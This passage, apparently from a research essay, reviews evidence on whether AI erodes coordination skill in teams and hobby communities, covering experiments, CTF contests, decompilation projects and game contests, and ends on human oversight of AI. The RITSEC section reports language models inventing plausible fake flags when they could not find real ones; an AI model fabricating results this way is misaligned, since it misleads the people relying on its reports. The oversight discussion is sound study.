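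Moving people between teams helps separate coordination skill from individual ability. Suppose Maya joins three teams, and tests of each member's individual ability predict that the teams will score 50, 60 and 70. They actually score 55, 65 and 75, so Maya adds 5 points beyond the prediction. If Maya added only 2 points after a year of working mostly with AI, while similar people who had worked mostly with other people still added 5, Maya would probably have lost some coordination skill.

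### One person with AI instead of two

The clearest evidence that AI reduces the need to coordinate comes from an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 791 of its professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4. Each pair worked remotely and had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants spent a day on a real problem from their own part of the business, for which they came up with five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. Experts rated the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

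| Group | Average quality, in standard deviations above people working alone without AI | Proposals in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% |

On average, one person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it, and people with AI gained almost nothing from having a partner. AI also provided some of the knowledge that a partner would have contributed. Without AI, researchers working alone tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI both groups proposed a similar mix.

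Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce an outstanding proposal, though their lead over individuals with AI could be due to chance (p = 0.061). Pairs also used twice as many people per proposal. A company with 100 people could expect 7 or 8 outstanding proposals whether they all worked alone with AI or in 50 pairs with AI. It would therefore have little reason to form pairs unless it needed each proposal to be as good as possible. A hobbyist deciding whether to look for a collaborator faces a similar choice, although many hobbyists also want companionship.

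The pairs were newly formed and worked together for only a day, so established partners might have gained more from each other. The assistant also used a 2024 model, and a person working alone could get much more help from a current one.

Pairs without AI were better at judging their own ideas. They chose the best of their five ideas about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI, whether alone or in pairs. Choosing at random would have given 20%. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that a human partner raises objections, while AI tends to agree. People with AI still produced better proposals because their initial ideas were better. The researchers did not test anyone later without AI, so this doesn't show that anyone's judgement or teamwork had got worse.

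### An AI player joins the team

AI can also replace one member of a team, leaving the others to work with it. In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) tested this with a game from Super Mario Party. Players share a screen and have one minute to collect ingredients for a recipe while avoiding running into each other.

Bruce Kogut describes the experiment in Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come On Board* (2024). The researchers formed 110 teams of two, and two teams at a time played side by side. After six rounds, they replaced one member of some teams with the game's built-in AI player, and everyone played six more rounds. Playing alone, the AI collected an average of 7.5 ingredients per round, compared with 6.4 for people, and only 3% of people outperformed it.

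If players collected as much in a team as they did alone, two people would collect 12.8 ingredients per round, and a person with the AI would collect 13.9, about 9% more. In the first round after the change, teams with an AI player collected 8% fewer than teams that had kept their members. The gap was half as large over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last round. Because the AI was the stronger player, teams that only matched the human teams may still have been collecting less than they could, through poor coordination or lack of effort.

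According to Columbia Business School, when an AI joined a team, people became worse at anticipating one another's movements and bumped into teammates more often. They also put in less effort and trusted their team less. 84% of those surveyed preferred a human teammate, even though the whole team earned a bonus for doing well.

Teams with low or medium skill lost the most, while highly skilled teams collected slightly more with the AI than before. Columbia Business School attributes this to the skilled teams' routines, which may have made it easier to adapt to a new player. But the researchers measured skill by having people play alone, so these teams did not necessarily have better routines. Skilled players may instead have had more attention to spare for an unfamiliar teammate.

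Any new teammate can disrupt a team, so part of the 8% figure may not be specific to AI. *Super Mario Meets AI* therefore also put new people into some teams. Kogut says the all-human team playing alongside also scored lower, but only when the newcomer was an AI. Those all-human teams had kept both members but now shared the screen with a player whose movements they could not predict.

The players' coordination got worse when the AI joined and improved as they got used to it. The experiment did not test whether they lost the ability to coordinate with people, because the AI stayed until the end. The researchers could have tested this by bringing back the original teammates for another six rounds.

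### AI opponents and playing with friends

AI can also lead people to spend more time with human teammates. In PUBG: Battlegrounds, dozens of players fight on one map until only one player or team is left. New players often gave up because veterans kept beating them, so in 2020 the game's developers began adding AI opponents to some matches. These opponents play slightly worse than the average human player, and nothing in the game identifies them as AI.

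The University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* reports that after AI opponents joined a video game, players spent about 50% more time in it and team play rose by about 28%. *Interlopers or Catalysts* finds that both effects were stronger among novices. People who had preferred to play with random teammates also became more likely to team up with friends.

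If the 28% refers to hours of team play, teamwork increased but became a smaller part of the game. For example, someone who used to play 10 hours a week, 5 of them in a team, would now play 15 hours, 6.4 of them in a team. Team play would fall from 50% to 43% of the total, but the player would get more practice working with others.

The researchers think that novices who win more often feel more capable and better able to contribute to a team. Some players say matches with AI opponents are relaxing enough to try things out with friends, whereas in all-human matches they worry about dragging the team down. But the researchers inferred these reasons from statistical links between players' success, confidence and later behaviour, so other explanations are possible, such as the matches becoming more fun.

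Practising more with friends doesn't necessarily make people better at coordinating against strong human opponents. People who trained with early chess computers became worse at exploiting human blunders, and friends who practise against weak opponents could develop similar gaps. Researchers could test this in the game modes that still allow only human players, by comparing teams that had practised against AI with teams that had spent as long playing against people.

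AI opponents had the opposite effect when they replaced rule-based computer opponents in an online racing game. People raced less and performed worse. The AI opponents made races more immersive, which encouraged people to play, but also more competitive, which discouraged them. Highly skilled players and those who enjoyed competition coped better.

The difference is most likely due to how hard the opponents were to beat. The AI made Battlegrounds easier for novices, who had been losing to veterans, but it made the racing game more competitive. In the racing game, people played most when their opponents were about as good as they were, which supports this explanation. The comparisons also differ, since AI partly replaced people in Battlegrounds and simpler programs in the racing game. Drivers compete individually, so the racing game is evidence about whether people keep playing, but not about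 teamwork.

### Fewer questions and more code to review

Programmers have long helped one another on Stack Overflow, a site where anyone can ask a question and volunteers post public answers. Asking a good question takes some coordination skill, because the asker has to work out what a stranger needs to know, cut the program down to the part that fails, and respond to requests for details. By answering, volunteers practise diagnosing other people's problems and explaining solutions.

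ChatGPT gave programmers another place to ask questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to these sites. Experienced and inexperienced users cut back by similar amounts, and votes on posts showed no significant change in quality, so the site was losing more than simple or repeated questions.

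Stack Overflow banned AI-written answers within a week of ChatGPT's release because many looked convincing but were wrong. Activity on the site fell while the ban was in force. A ban can protect readers from bad answers, but it can't stop people from asking a chatbot instead. Stack Overflow's ban may have kept some volunteers who would have left if AI answers had flooded the site, or driven away some who wanted to use AI. To measure the ban's effect, researchers would need to compare Stack Overflow with a similar site that allowed AI answers.

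*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found no decline in Reddit's programming communities comparable to Stack Overflow's, and suggests that stronger social ties protected them. It also found that Stack Overflow's decline was concentrated among newer users. This seems to conflict with the finding that experienced and inexperienced users cut back equally, but the two studies may have measured experience differently, for example by account age in one and number of posts in the other. If newcomers are leaving, Stack Overflow loses the people who would have become its next volunteers.

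These studies show that people had fewer public exchanges in which to practise asking and explaining. They don't show whether people practised elsewhere, such as with colleagues or in private chat groups, or whether anyone got worse at either skill. Researchers could test people's ability to ask questions by having programmers write one about an unfamiliar bug, without AI, and counting how many times a volunteer had to ask for missing information.

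AI can also increase the need to coordinate in open-source projects. Song, Agarwal and Wen (2024), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*, found that GitHub Copilot increased projects' code contributions by about 6%, partly because more people took part. But merging the changes into the software took about 8% longer because developers discussed them more.

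The extra work does not fall equally on everyone. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu et al., 2025) found that core developers reviewed 6.5% more code after Copilot's introduction and wrote 19% less of their own, so they got more practice at reviewing and less at programming. Longer discussions could give newcomers more practice too, if they understand the code they submitted and can explain their choices. If they only paste a reviewer's comments into the AI and send back its reply, the reviewer is coordinating with a program and the newcomer learns little.

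Both studies cover an early period when Copilot mostly suggested the next few lines of code. Current agents can write a whole change and respond to reviews by themselves, which probably increases the amount of code to review. But agents can also do some of the reviewing, so these figures do not predict how much practice people get today.

### Taking turns on a one-lane road

Two cars that meet on a narrow road can pass only if one gives way, which makes driving a simple way to study reciprocity. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, paired 300 people over the internet and had them steer small robot cars towards each other on a one-lane road. Each pair drove ten rounds, and drivers earned up to $1.50 a round, with less for taking longer. Leaving the road cut a car's speed by 75%, but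 if neither driver left it, they crashed and earned nothing.

Suppose a driver who stays on the road earns 10 points, a driver who swerves earns 6, and both earn 0 if they crash. Each driver averages 8 points if they take turns swerving, but only 6 if both swerve every time. Taking turns is best for the pair, but one driver has to swerve first without knowing whether the other will do the same next time.

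Some pairs had autosteering, which swerves both cars at the last moment if neither driver has given way. Suppose each driver loses 3 points when this happens, so that both earn 7. A driver who goes straight now earns 10 if the other swerves and 7 if not, while one who swerves earns 6. Neither has a reason to give way, even though they would each average 8 by taking turns.

Other pairs had autobraking, which stops the car once when it gets close to an obstacle but leaves the driver to steer around it. Some had both systems, and some had neither. Half of the pairs could also send two ready-made messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!". The table gives the percentage of rounds in which drivers gave way as part of taking turns.

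| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Autobraking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Autosteering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Messages helped drivers take turns, but not if they had autosteering. Drivers with autosteering also messaged each other less, sending at least one message 15.3% of the time, compared with 42.3% for drivers without assistance. Autobraking slowed the cars down and gave drivers more time to work out what the other would do. Even without messages, it raised the share of rounds in which exactly one driver gave way from 34.6% to 48.6%.

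Money cannot fully explain the results. In pairs with both systems, the cars slowed down so much before swerving automatically that a driver did better to give way, and a pair would have earned the most by taking turns. These pairs still rarely took turns. One possible reason is that drivers who knew they couldn't crash head-on no longer saw the other car as a problem they had to solve together.

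Drivers with autosteering reached the goal 2.5 seconds sooner on average than drivers without assistance, and they earned more than even the pairs who took turns. In practice, taking turns requires people to slow down and watch each other, which the simple point system above does not include. A community that judges a tool only by how quickly members finish their work would therefore choose autosteering and might not notice that members had stopped making concessions.

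In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 120 pairs, half driving robot cars and half driving virtual cars on a screen. Without autosteering, pairs who could send messages took turns in 24.7% of rounds with robot cars and 17.3% with virtual ones. With autosteering, no pair took turns in either setting, but crashes fell and earnings rose.

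With autosteering, people drove without regard for the other person's interests 66.6% of the time, up from 19.4%. One driver with autosteering wrote, "I wasn't really concerned about the other driver". Drivers without it more often described themselves and their partner as a team. Autosteering also stopped people from taking turns in virtual spaces, which matters because online communities meet there.

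Autobraking complements the driver's decisions, while autosteering substitutes for them. Other software could differ in the same way. For example, if two open-source contributors are editing the same file, a tool that warns them leaves them to agree on what to do, while one that combines their changes automatically makes that conversation unnecessary. Game add-ons that show each team member where to go might also remove a reason to talk.

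These comparisons are limited because the drivers were strangers who met for one session and could say only two things to each other. Members of a guild or a software project may care about their reputation, expect to work together for years, and have other reasons to talk. They might keep making concessions to one another even when a tool makes those concessions unnecessary.

### After the assistance is switched off

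Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis also tested how people interact after the assistance ends. Fifteen pairs drove five rounds with autosteering and then five without it, knowing that it was off. In the later rounds, they did not give way significantly more often than the researchers would have expected if the system had stayed on. They also did not change their driving or send significantly more messages. By contrast, pairs who started without autosteering and then received it adjusted quickly.

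This result comes closest to showing lower ability, but it is weak evidence. With only 15 pairs and five rounds, the experiment could easily have missed a partial recovery. These pairs had also used autosteering from the start, so they had no chance to learn to take turns with each other. At most, the result suggests that autosteering delayed the habit of taking turns, rather than making people lose a habit they already had.

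The drivers may have had all the ability they needed. After watching the other car go straight for five rounds, a driver had good reason to expect it to do so again. Most adults know how to let another car pass, and these drivers might have done so at once with a new partner. If so, autosteering had affected what the two people expected of each other, and a short conversation might also have been enough to fix the problem.

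| Evidence | Need to coordinate | Practice at coordinating | Ability without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procter & Gamble trial | Lower | Not measured | Not tested |
| Super Mario Party | Still high | Continued, with an AI teammate | Not tested |
| Battlegrounds | Still high in teams | Probably more | Not tested |
| Stack Overflow | Lower for people asking questions | Less on the site | Not tested |
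| Copilot in open source | Higher | More discussion and review | Not tested |
| Driving with autosteering | Lower | Less | No clear recovery in 15 pairs |

There is good evidence that AI can reduce the need to coordinate. With AI, people practise coordinating less in some settings and more in others. None of these results shows that AI erodes coordination skill.

A better driving experiment would have pairs drive without assistance until they had learned to take turns, give half of them autosteering for several sessions, and then switch it off. Some drivers would keep their partner and others would get a new one. If former users of autosteering did worse than the comparison group only when they kept their partner, the cause would probably be mistrust. If they also did worse with new partners who had never used it, they would probably have lost some skill.

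Programming clubs could run a year-long version by randomly assigning teams either to practise together or to have each member practise alone with AI. In a final contest without AI, some teams would keep their usual members and others would get new ones. The organisers should also record how the teams talk, to see whether members still check one another's work.

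## Contests and hobby projects that closed or changed their rules

In 2026 several organisers cancelled contests or closed hobby projects and gave AI as the reason. These closures do not by themselves prove that AI erodes skill. A community's members may become less skilled, but its contests may also stop showing who is skilled, and members may have less reason to practise or may lose the place where they met.

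Suppose a chess club can no longer keep phones out of its tournament. The results immediately stop showing who plays best, even though nobody has become worse at chess. Over the next few months, some members may stop studying because honest play doesn't win, and others may stop coming. These members may then get worse at chess, but only a test without phones would show it.

### Security contests

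Capture the flag contests (CTFs) teach people how computer systems break. Organisers build small programs or websites with deliberate weaknesses and hide a short piece of text, the flag, inside each one. Teams score points by getting in and submitting the flag. In the most common format, called Jeopardy after the quiz show, teams choose from a board of separate challenges over a day or two.

*Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (Debono, 2026) describes how these contests train newcomers. Players try a challenge, fail, and read an explanation by someone who solved it. After enough contests they write explanations for others, and many go on to set challenges themselves. This resembles the path Lave and Wenger described, from simple tasks to central roles. Most participants are students, and the prize they want most is often a paid trip to an on-site final.

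Players have used chatbots in CTFs since GPT-4 came out in 2023. A single prompt could then solve many medium-difficulty challenges, but hard challenges still decided the results. *The CTF scene is dead* (kabir.au, 1 May 2026), an essay by a player whose team regularly finished in the top ten of major international contests, dates the real change to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. With that model, players could write a short program that set an AI agent to work on every challenge, wait an hour, and look only at the challenges it hadn't solved.

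Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) gives figures from BSidesSF, a contest in San Francisco. In 2025, almost half the players in the room had ChatGPT open, but only the winning team came close to solving every challenge. In 2026, 16 teams solved every challenge and at least 25 teams solved each one, although the challenges were not much easier. One of the security company's employees, who played alone and came fifth in 2025, estimates that the same performance without AI would have placed about 75th in 2026.

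That player had not become worse at security, so the drop of 70 places means that the ranking measured skill less well. With a $100-a-month subscription and a one-line prompt, the employee's own agents solved almost every challenge, but too slowly to reach the top ten, because ties went to the fastest team. The leading teams' software detected new challenges, started several agents on each one and submitted the flags automatically. The winners also ran different models in parallel and used another model to pass on useful discoveries.

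*The Death of the CTF*, a white paper by a security practitioner, looks for AI's effect over a longer period. It uses data from Hack The Box, a training site that releases practice machines for people to break into. The data cover 423 machines between March 2017 and October 2025 and record how long the first person took to gain full control of each. After ChatGPT's release, the median time fell from 55 minutes to 29 on easy machines, and from more than 15 hours to about 5 on the hardest.

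A steady trend could produce drops of this size without any sudden change when ChatGPT arrived. Times fell by about 16.5% a year over the whole period, a rate that would halve them in just under four years, and the midpoints of the two periods are a little over four years apart. The evidence is also limited because the records cover only the fastest person on each machine and don't show whether that person used AI.

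### What happens to beginners

Some players say that beginners can still learn from the challenges. An essay on kabir.au responds that CTFs also let beginners see their own progress as they solved more challenges, placed higher and joined better teams. When teams using AI agents fill the scoreboard, a beginner who works hard sees no progress and feels pressure to use AI before developing the instincts it replaces.

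This argument is mainly about motivation, since beginners still have places to learn. The essayist recommends that they practise on training sites such as picoGym and Hack The Box, where they have less to gain by cheating. Beginners who enjoy the puzzles may continue there without a competitive ranking, but those who came to compete may not. Neither the essay nor Debono's announcement reports a test of newcomers' skill without AI.

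Challenge authors may also be losing their motive. An author can spend weeks on a challenge that an agent solves in minutes, and Debono points out that the author then gets no feedback from people who worked through it. kabir.au reports that Plaid CTF, one of the best-regarded contests, has stopped running, and that several leading teams now play with fewer people or not at all. If so, newcomers are losing both challenges and experienced players to learn from. But the essay gives no counts, and someone whose friends are leaving will notice departures more readily than arrivals.

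### Banning AI, or asking people to say whether they used it

At its 2026 contest, RITSEC, a student security club in New York State, tried a strict ban on showing AI any part of a challenge. Contestants could still ask AI general questions, such as what a common type of attack is. One of the organisers explains on sylvie.fyi (2026) how they enforced the ban.

The organiser wrote some challenges that would take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes to understand but an AI almost no time. If a team solved one within ten minutes, the organisers looked at the team's other work and asked how it had found the answers. Honest teams explained enthusiastically and often had opinions about the challenge. Most of the teams they questioned sent polished text and code that an AI had clearly written. The easiest sign to spot was an invented flag. When a language model couldn't find the real flag, it often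 made up a plausible one, and people submitted it without checking.

The organisers disqualified just over 100 of about 800 teams. They did little checking beyond the top 50 or so, so the true number of rule-breakers was probably much higher. Of the 50 highest-ranked teams in the world at the time, 36 entered, and the organisers disqualified 28 of them. That rate can't be assumed for the other entrants, because many teams reach the top by using AI. Some decisions were also wrong. About 20 teams appealed and one succeeded, and an innocent team that didn't appeal would still be counted as a rule-breaker.

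Several of the appeals involved teams in which most members had followed the rules while a few secretly used AI and lied to the others about it. Teammates who can't trust each other's accounts of how they solved a problem will find it harder to divide the work or learn from one another. Two of the disqualified teams appeared to belong to staff at the AI companies Anthropic and Z.ai. Someone at Anthropic acknowledged the complaint and promised new safeguards.

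KalmarCTF instead let teams declare that they made little use of AI and appear on a separate "humans only" scoreboard. The scoreboard carried no prizes, so teams had little to gain by lying. sylvie.fyi reports that players largely praised the idea. An opt-in scoreboard doesn't prove anyone's skill, but it gives people who want to compete without relying on AI their own ranking, which may be enough to motivate hobbyists. It would not suit a contest that awards places in a final or that employers use to choose recruits.

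### Can the format adapt?

OtterSec, the security company where Debono works, set up the Save CTFs Fund in mid-2026 with $100,000 for contests that try new formats. Debono blames Jeopardy scoring, in which each challenge is either solved or not. Once AI can solve nearly all the challenges, the ranking depends on luck and how much each team can spend on AI. Writing harder challenges does not help for long, because a new model may solve them by the day of the contest.

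Debono wants challenges in which teams can keep outdoing one another. In one that he ran in June 2026, teams had to work out how a shooting game communicated with its server, then write bots to beat the other teams' bots. The scores reflected teams' effort, and teams found different strategies, which they discussed afterwards. He admits that it is unclear how to do the same for other kinds of challenge, such as cryptography. In an older format, attack/defence, each team protects its own copy of a program while attacking everyone else's. This requires teamwork, but teams can win through preparation and tricks that have little to do with finding weaknesses.

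These formats allow AI, so they would measure how well people and AI work together, as centaur chess does. Such a contest could rank teams accurately again but still give members little reason to learn to find weaknesses themselves. Debono also suggests on-site contests without AI, and live ones in which players share their screens. Both would test unaided skill, though an on-site event costs more and excludes people who can't travel.

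*The Death of the CTF* is more optimistic about AI-assisted play, arguing that the best competitors have always automated repetitive work. It recommends separate tracks, with players labelling the solutions they found using AI. Members of Organizers, a semi-retired top team, told Include Security that the hardest contests still had enjoyable challenges that AI couldn't solve, often involving poorly documented software. Models have improved a good deal since then. kabir.au also objects that few people ever reach such contests, and that AI agents can take the places in the easier qualifying rounds.

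The essayist is especially impatient with people who say "just adapt bro", and asks what players are supposed to adapt into. If the competition is now about directing AI agents, the essayist argues, organisers should say so. Both sides accept that an open online scoreboard no longer measures what people can do by themselves, but they disagree about whether whatever contest comes next will be worth entering.

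### decomp.dev

The hobbyist who ran decomp.dev decided not to set new rules, unlike the CTF organisers who are trying them. The site tracked volunteers' attempts to rebuild the source code of old video games. Games reach players as machine code, which a console can run but people can hardly read. In matching decompilation, volunteers write readable code that the original tools turn back into exactly the same machine code. According to a post on Willison's blog, the readable code should also look like something a programmer of the time would plausibly have written.

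Decompiling a medium-sized game used to take years, even with several active contributors. A hobbyist who goes by Encounter started decomp.dev in 2024 and gave each project a progress bar to keep people motivated. On 15 October, Encounter announced that the site was closing because "the community aspect of decompilation has been broken" (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*).

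Encounter complains mostly about how people behave, while Koebler's headline says AI made the work too easy. Encounter says AI can speed up decompilation considerably with good guidance and human review. But some people copied a project that volunteers were still working on, had AI "finish" it and gave nothing back. Others rushed out barely working PC versions, or used AI just to raise the percentage on the progress bar. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) adds that Encounter saw decompiling a game mainly as a way to understand how it worked. People can now publish a playable version without understanding any of the code.

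Encounter removed decomp.dev's public index and stopped accepting new projects, but kept the pages and histories of existing projects and continued to track them, according to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*. Encounter did not want to ban AI-assisted projects and, working alone, did not have the energy to define a good decompilation and enforce that standard across hundreds of projects.

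The progress bar became much less motivating because a rising percentage no longer meant that somebody had worked for it. Newcomers lost the index, where they could find projects to join. The announcement is not evidence of skill loss, though. Most people who publish AI-made versions without understanding them never had the skill, and a volunteer who has spent three years on a game still knows how to decompile one.

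Some people were still learning. Encounter acknowledges that the new attention brought sincere contributors as well as opportunists. In *Decomp Academy*, jackpriceburns describes starting to decompile *Star Fox Adventures* with no decompilation experience and hardly any experience with the programming languages involved. Good teaching material was hard to find, so after a few months jackpriceburns built an interactive course for other beginners.

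### Two contests for home-made games

The Australian STEM Video Game Challenge ran for 12 years. School students, alone or in teams of up to four, made a game on a set theme, along with a design document and a short trailer. In November 2026 the educational research organisation ACER, which ran the challenge, said that year's contest would be the last. *Student Game Development Competition Shut Down Because Kids Kept Submitting AI Slop* (Parrish, 2026) quotes ACER's Cathy Zemaitis as saying that AI was "making it harder to judge what students made themselves" and moving the programme away from its original purpose.

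The Atari Homebrew Awards honoured new games that hobbyists write for old Atari machines. Part of the appeal is the difficulty. The Atari 2600, for example, has only 128 bytes of working memory, enough to store about 128 characters of text. The host, James of ZeroPage Homebrew, suspended the ninth awards in November. According to GamesRadar+'s *"Flood of new AI games" kills retro homebrew competition* (2026), some developers were releasing several games a week with AI. James wanted to reward only people who had written their own code, but could not reliably tell how much AI had contributed to each game. Deciding what to allow was also hard, for example whether someone could use AI just for testing.

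Both organisers say they can no longer measure entrants' skill. Entrants work at home for weeks, so judges see only the finished game. Organisers could have finalists change a rule of their game in front of the judges, much as the Chinese artists have to draw live. But this would take a lot of volunteers' time, and some organisers may not want to question schoolchildren in this way.

The contest also gave some students a reason to make games and to meet. Parrish quotes a parent whose teenage son had entered for several years with friends. They met regularly, discussed ideas and built a game together, and the contest made them feel "part of a wider community". The friends were practising teamwork as well as programming. They could keep making games without the contest, but they would have no deadline and no other teams to compare themselves with. The Atari developers can still publish and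 discuss their games, and James hopes to bring the awards back.

### World of Warcraft without its add-ons

Blizzard, which makes the online game *World of Warcraft*, took on a similar problem that did not involve generative AI. In the game's raids, a large group of players fights a powerful boss. In one kind of challenge, five players are given bombs at once, and each has to carry theirs to a safe place. The group can agree on a plan beforehand or call out positions during the fight. For years, though, most serious groups used add-ons, small programs written by other players. The best known, WeakAuras, could be set up to tell each player exactly where to run.

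In Blizzard's *Combat Philosophy and Addon Disarmament in Midnight*, game director Ion Hazzikostas explains the reasons for restricting such tools. Add-ons used to display information, but they increasingly made decisions, which a computer with complete information does faster and more accurately than any person. Many groups required members to install them. Fights then felt too easy, so Blizzard made them harder, which put players without add-ons at a clear disadvantage. Blizzard's stated aim was to make the game fairer and more approachable. Hazzikostas does not say that players had become worse at coordinating.

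Blizzard's designers say that players got fewer chances to practise coordinating. In PC Gamer's *World of Warcraft director admits it's too hard without combat mods*, lead encounter designer Dylan Barker explains that add-ons solved coordination puzzles so well that the team used fewer and fewer of these puzzles and made fights harder through speed and dodging instead. Even groups that refused to use add-ons therefore had fewer problems to solve by talking. Hazzikostas says that in one puzzle, groups failed a few times because someone had set up the WeakAuras add-on wrongly, and after that players only had to "run to a star".

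With the *Midnight* expansion in early 2026, Blizzard stopped *World of Warcraft* add-ons from using most information about the current fight to work out what a player should do. Add-ons can still change how that information looks on the screen. Blizzard also gave players clearer warnings and more time to react. According to Barker's PC Gamer article, *World of Warcraft: Midnight's lack of combat addons lets the devs make raids harder*, one of the new raids gets harder by demanding more communication and coordination, where earlier raids would have made players dodge more attacks.

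Blizzard Watch's *What the heck is happening with my WoW addons in Midnight?* (2025) described players' reactions before the launch as "largely extremely negative". Reactions were more mixed afterwards. Blizzard Watch's *How are you coping in Midnight's new addon-light era?* (2026) describes a player who, two months after the change, was still trying to cast spells that weren't ready. The player had used WeakAuras for five years, after about 14 years without it. This could be a small case of skill loss, but the player was also learning to read a different display. The writer had heard of few people who had to quit, but noted that players who relied on add-ons because of a disability had the most at stake.

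Inven Global's *World of Warcraft: Midnight addon restrictions fail* reports that guilds racing to be the first in the world to finish a raid soon got around the restrictions by writing their own add-ons to assign tasks, which they used openly on their broadcasts. Blizzard had just changed one boss's shield ability to affect eight players at a time instead of four, and the guilds decided that this would be extremely difficult to handle without help. In Icy Veins' *Blizzard Interview*, designer Taylor Sanders concedes that some top players still felt they had to use such tools, and says that the next update, patch 12.1, closes the loophole.

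Hazzikostas said in July that "the vast majority of people are completing the same level of content" as before, according to GamesRadar+'s *Blizzard knows World of Warcraft's removal of raid add-ons is "controversial"* (2026). Years of using add-ons had evidently not left most players helpless. But Blizzard had adjusted the fights for players without add-ons, so completing the same level of content doesn't show that players coordinate as well as their add-ons did. A fairer test would give the same new puzzle to groups that had relied on add-ons and to equally experienced groups that had not, and count the attempts each needed.

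Blizzard needed a second round of restrictions even though it runs the game and controls what information add-ons receive. Organisers of security contests (CTFs) lack that advantage, because they have no control over the computers that contestants use at home.

### Why closures are easier to find

Any search for what AI has done to communities will overrepresent closures, because they are easy to report. A closure has a date, a statement and disappointed members to interview, while a contest that changes two rules and runs again next year rarely makes the news. People who leave a hobby in anger may also be more likely to write about it than those who still enjoy it and are busy practising.

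Counting the closures in which organisers mention AI can overstate its effect. Suppose 20 of 200 small contests end in a normal year because their organisers graduate, move away or get tired. If 25 end in 2026 and most of their organisers mention AI, it may still account for only five of the closures. AI can also be the last of several reasons. Encounter ran decomp.dev alone, and James had to keep up with a growing number of games. Communities that depend on one or two volunteers may be the first to close when entries multiply and each one takes longer to check. To measure AI's effect, researchers should start from a list of contests that existed before 2022, find out what became of each, and count new ones as well.

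Some communities have kept their members or gained new ones. The IOI had about 17% more contestants in 2026 than the year before, although this depends on how many countries send a team. Chess has more rated players than ever. Codeforces and AtCoder changed their rules and continued to run contests. In the Icy Veins interview, one interviewer said that participation in *World of Warcraft*'s timed five-player dungeons in the first season after the add-on changes was among the highest in the game's history. Blizzard's designers credited more enjoyable characters and dungeons that were easier to get into, but a new expansion would probably have attracted players anyway.

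Attendance can also hide a decline. About 800 teams entered RITSEC's contest, but that figure doesn't show how many solved the challenges themselves. Stack Overflow likewise stayed open while its members asked and answered fewer questions. A contest that admits AI users may grow for several years while people who used to compete without AI gradually leave, and their departure would not make the news. Organisers could track this by counting how many people return each year to events or scoreboards where they compete without AI.

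## What skill loss would mean for people who oversee AI

Someone who learns to find security flaws by entering contests, or to review code by working on an open-source project, may later do the same for a living. The work they check increasingly comes from AI systems. If communities train fewer of these people, or if skilled people lose their skill, more AI mistakes could go unnoticed in hospitals, law firms and the companies that build AI.

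The argument for worrying about this has four premises:

1. Overseers need skill in the field they check.
2. People build and keep that skill through practice.
3. AI is replacing the practice.
4. Nothing else will supply the skill.

The worry is justified only in fields where all four conditions are true. Tournament chess, for example, doesn't meet all four, because players still have to find their own moves and so AI has not replaced the practice.

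### Do overseers need to know the field?

The classic argument for the first premise comes from factories and aircraft. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes designers who automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then rely on those same people to watch for faults and take over when the machine can't handle a situation. An operator has to know how the readings from a chemical batch should change over time to notice a fault, and needs more skill than usual to take over, because something has probably gone wrong by then. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds that people without the skill wouldn't know what to look for.

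Research on people who work with AI supports this. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, studied 20 professionals. Experts more often broke a task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its work critically, while novices more often delegated, copied and pasted, and checked the output only superficially. Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Like a Lawyer in the Age of Generative AI*, argue that lawyers struggle to evaluate AI's answers to complex or unfamiliar questions, and that junior lawyers struggle most. The programmers who learned a new library with AI did worst at finding errors, a skill Shen and Tamkin consider crucial for noticing when AI-written code is wrong.

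People often judge work they couldn't do themselves. Checking a finished sudoku takes a minute, even if solving it took an hour. A game designer who can't program will notice when a character falls through the floor, but not when the game stores players' passwords where anyone can read them, since that doesn't affect how it plays. Overseers need skill in the field mainly to catch faults like this, which don't show up in the result or in a simple test.

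Even people who keep their skills may not be able to oversee AI well. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. If a computer makes decisions faster and better than the operator, the operator can't check each one as it happens and can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". In a study by Jussupow and colleagues that Yao reviews, wrong AI advice led to more wrong diagnoses than no advice did, among both experienced radiologists and novice doctors.

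People may also have the skill and not use it. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment in which people withheld judgement 35% of the time without AI, but only 1% when AI advice appeared automatically. The researchers had chosen questions on which the advice was almost always wrong. Rewarding accuracy made people more accurate and more willing to withhold judgement, though still far less so than people without AI. The researchers concluded that AI had changed people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their ability. They did not test whether people defer as much to advice that is usually right.

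### Does the skill fade without practice?

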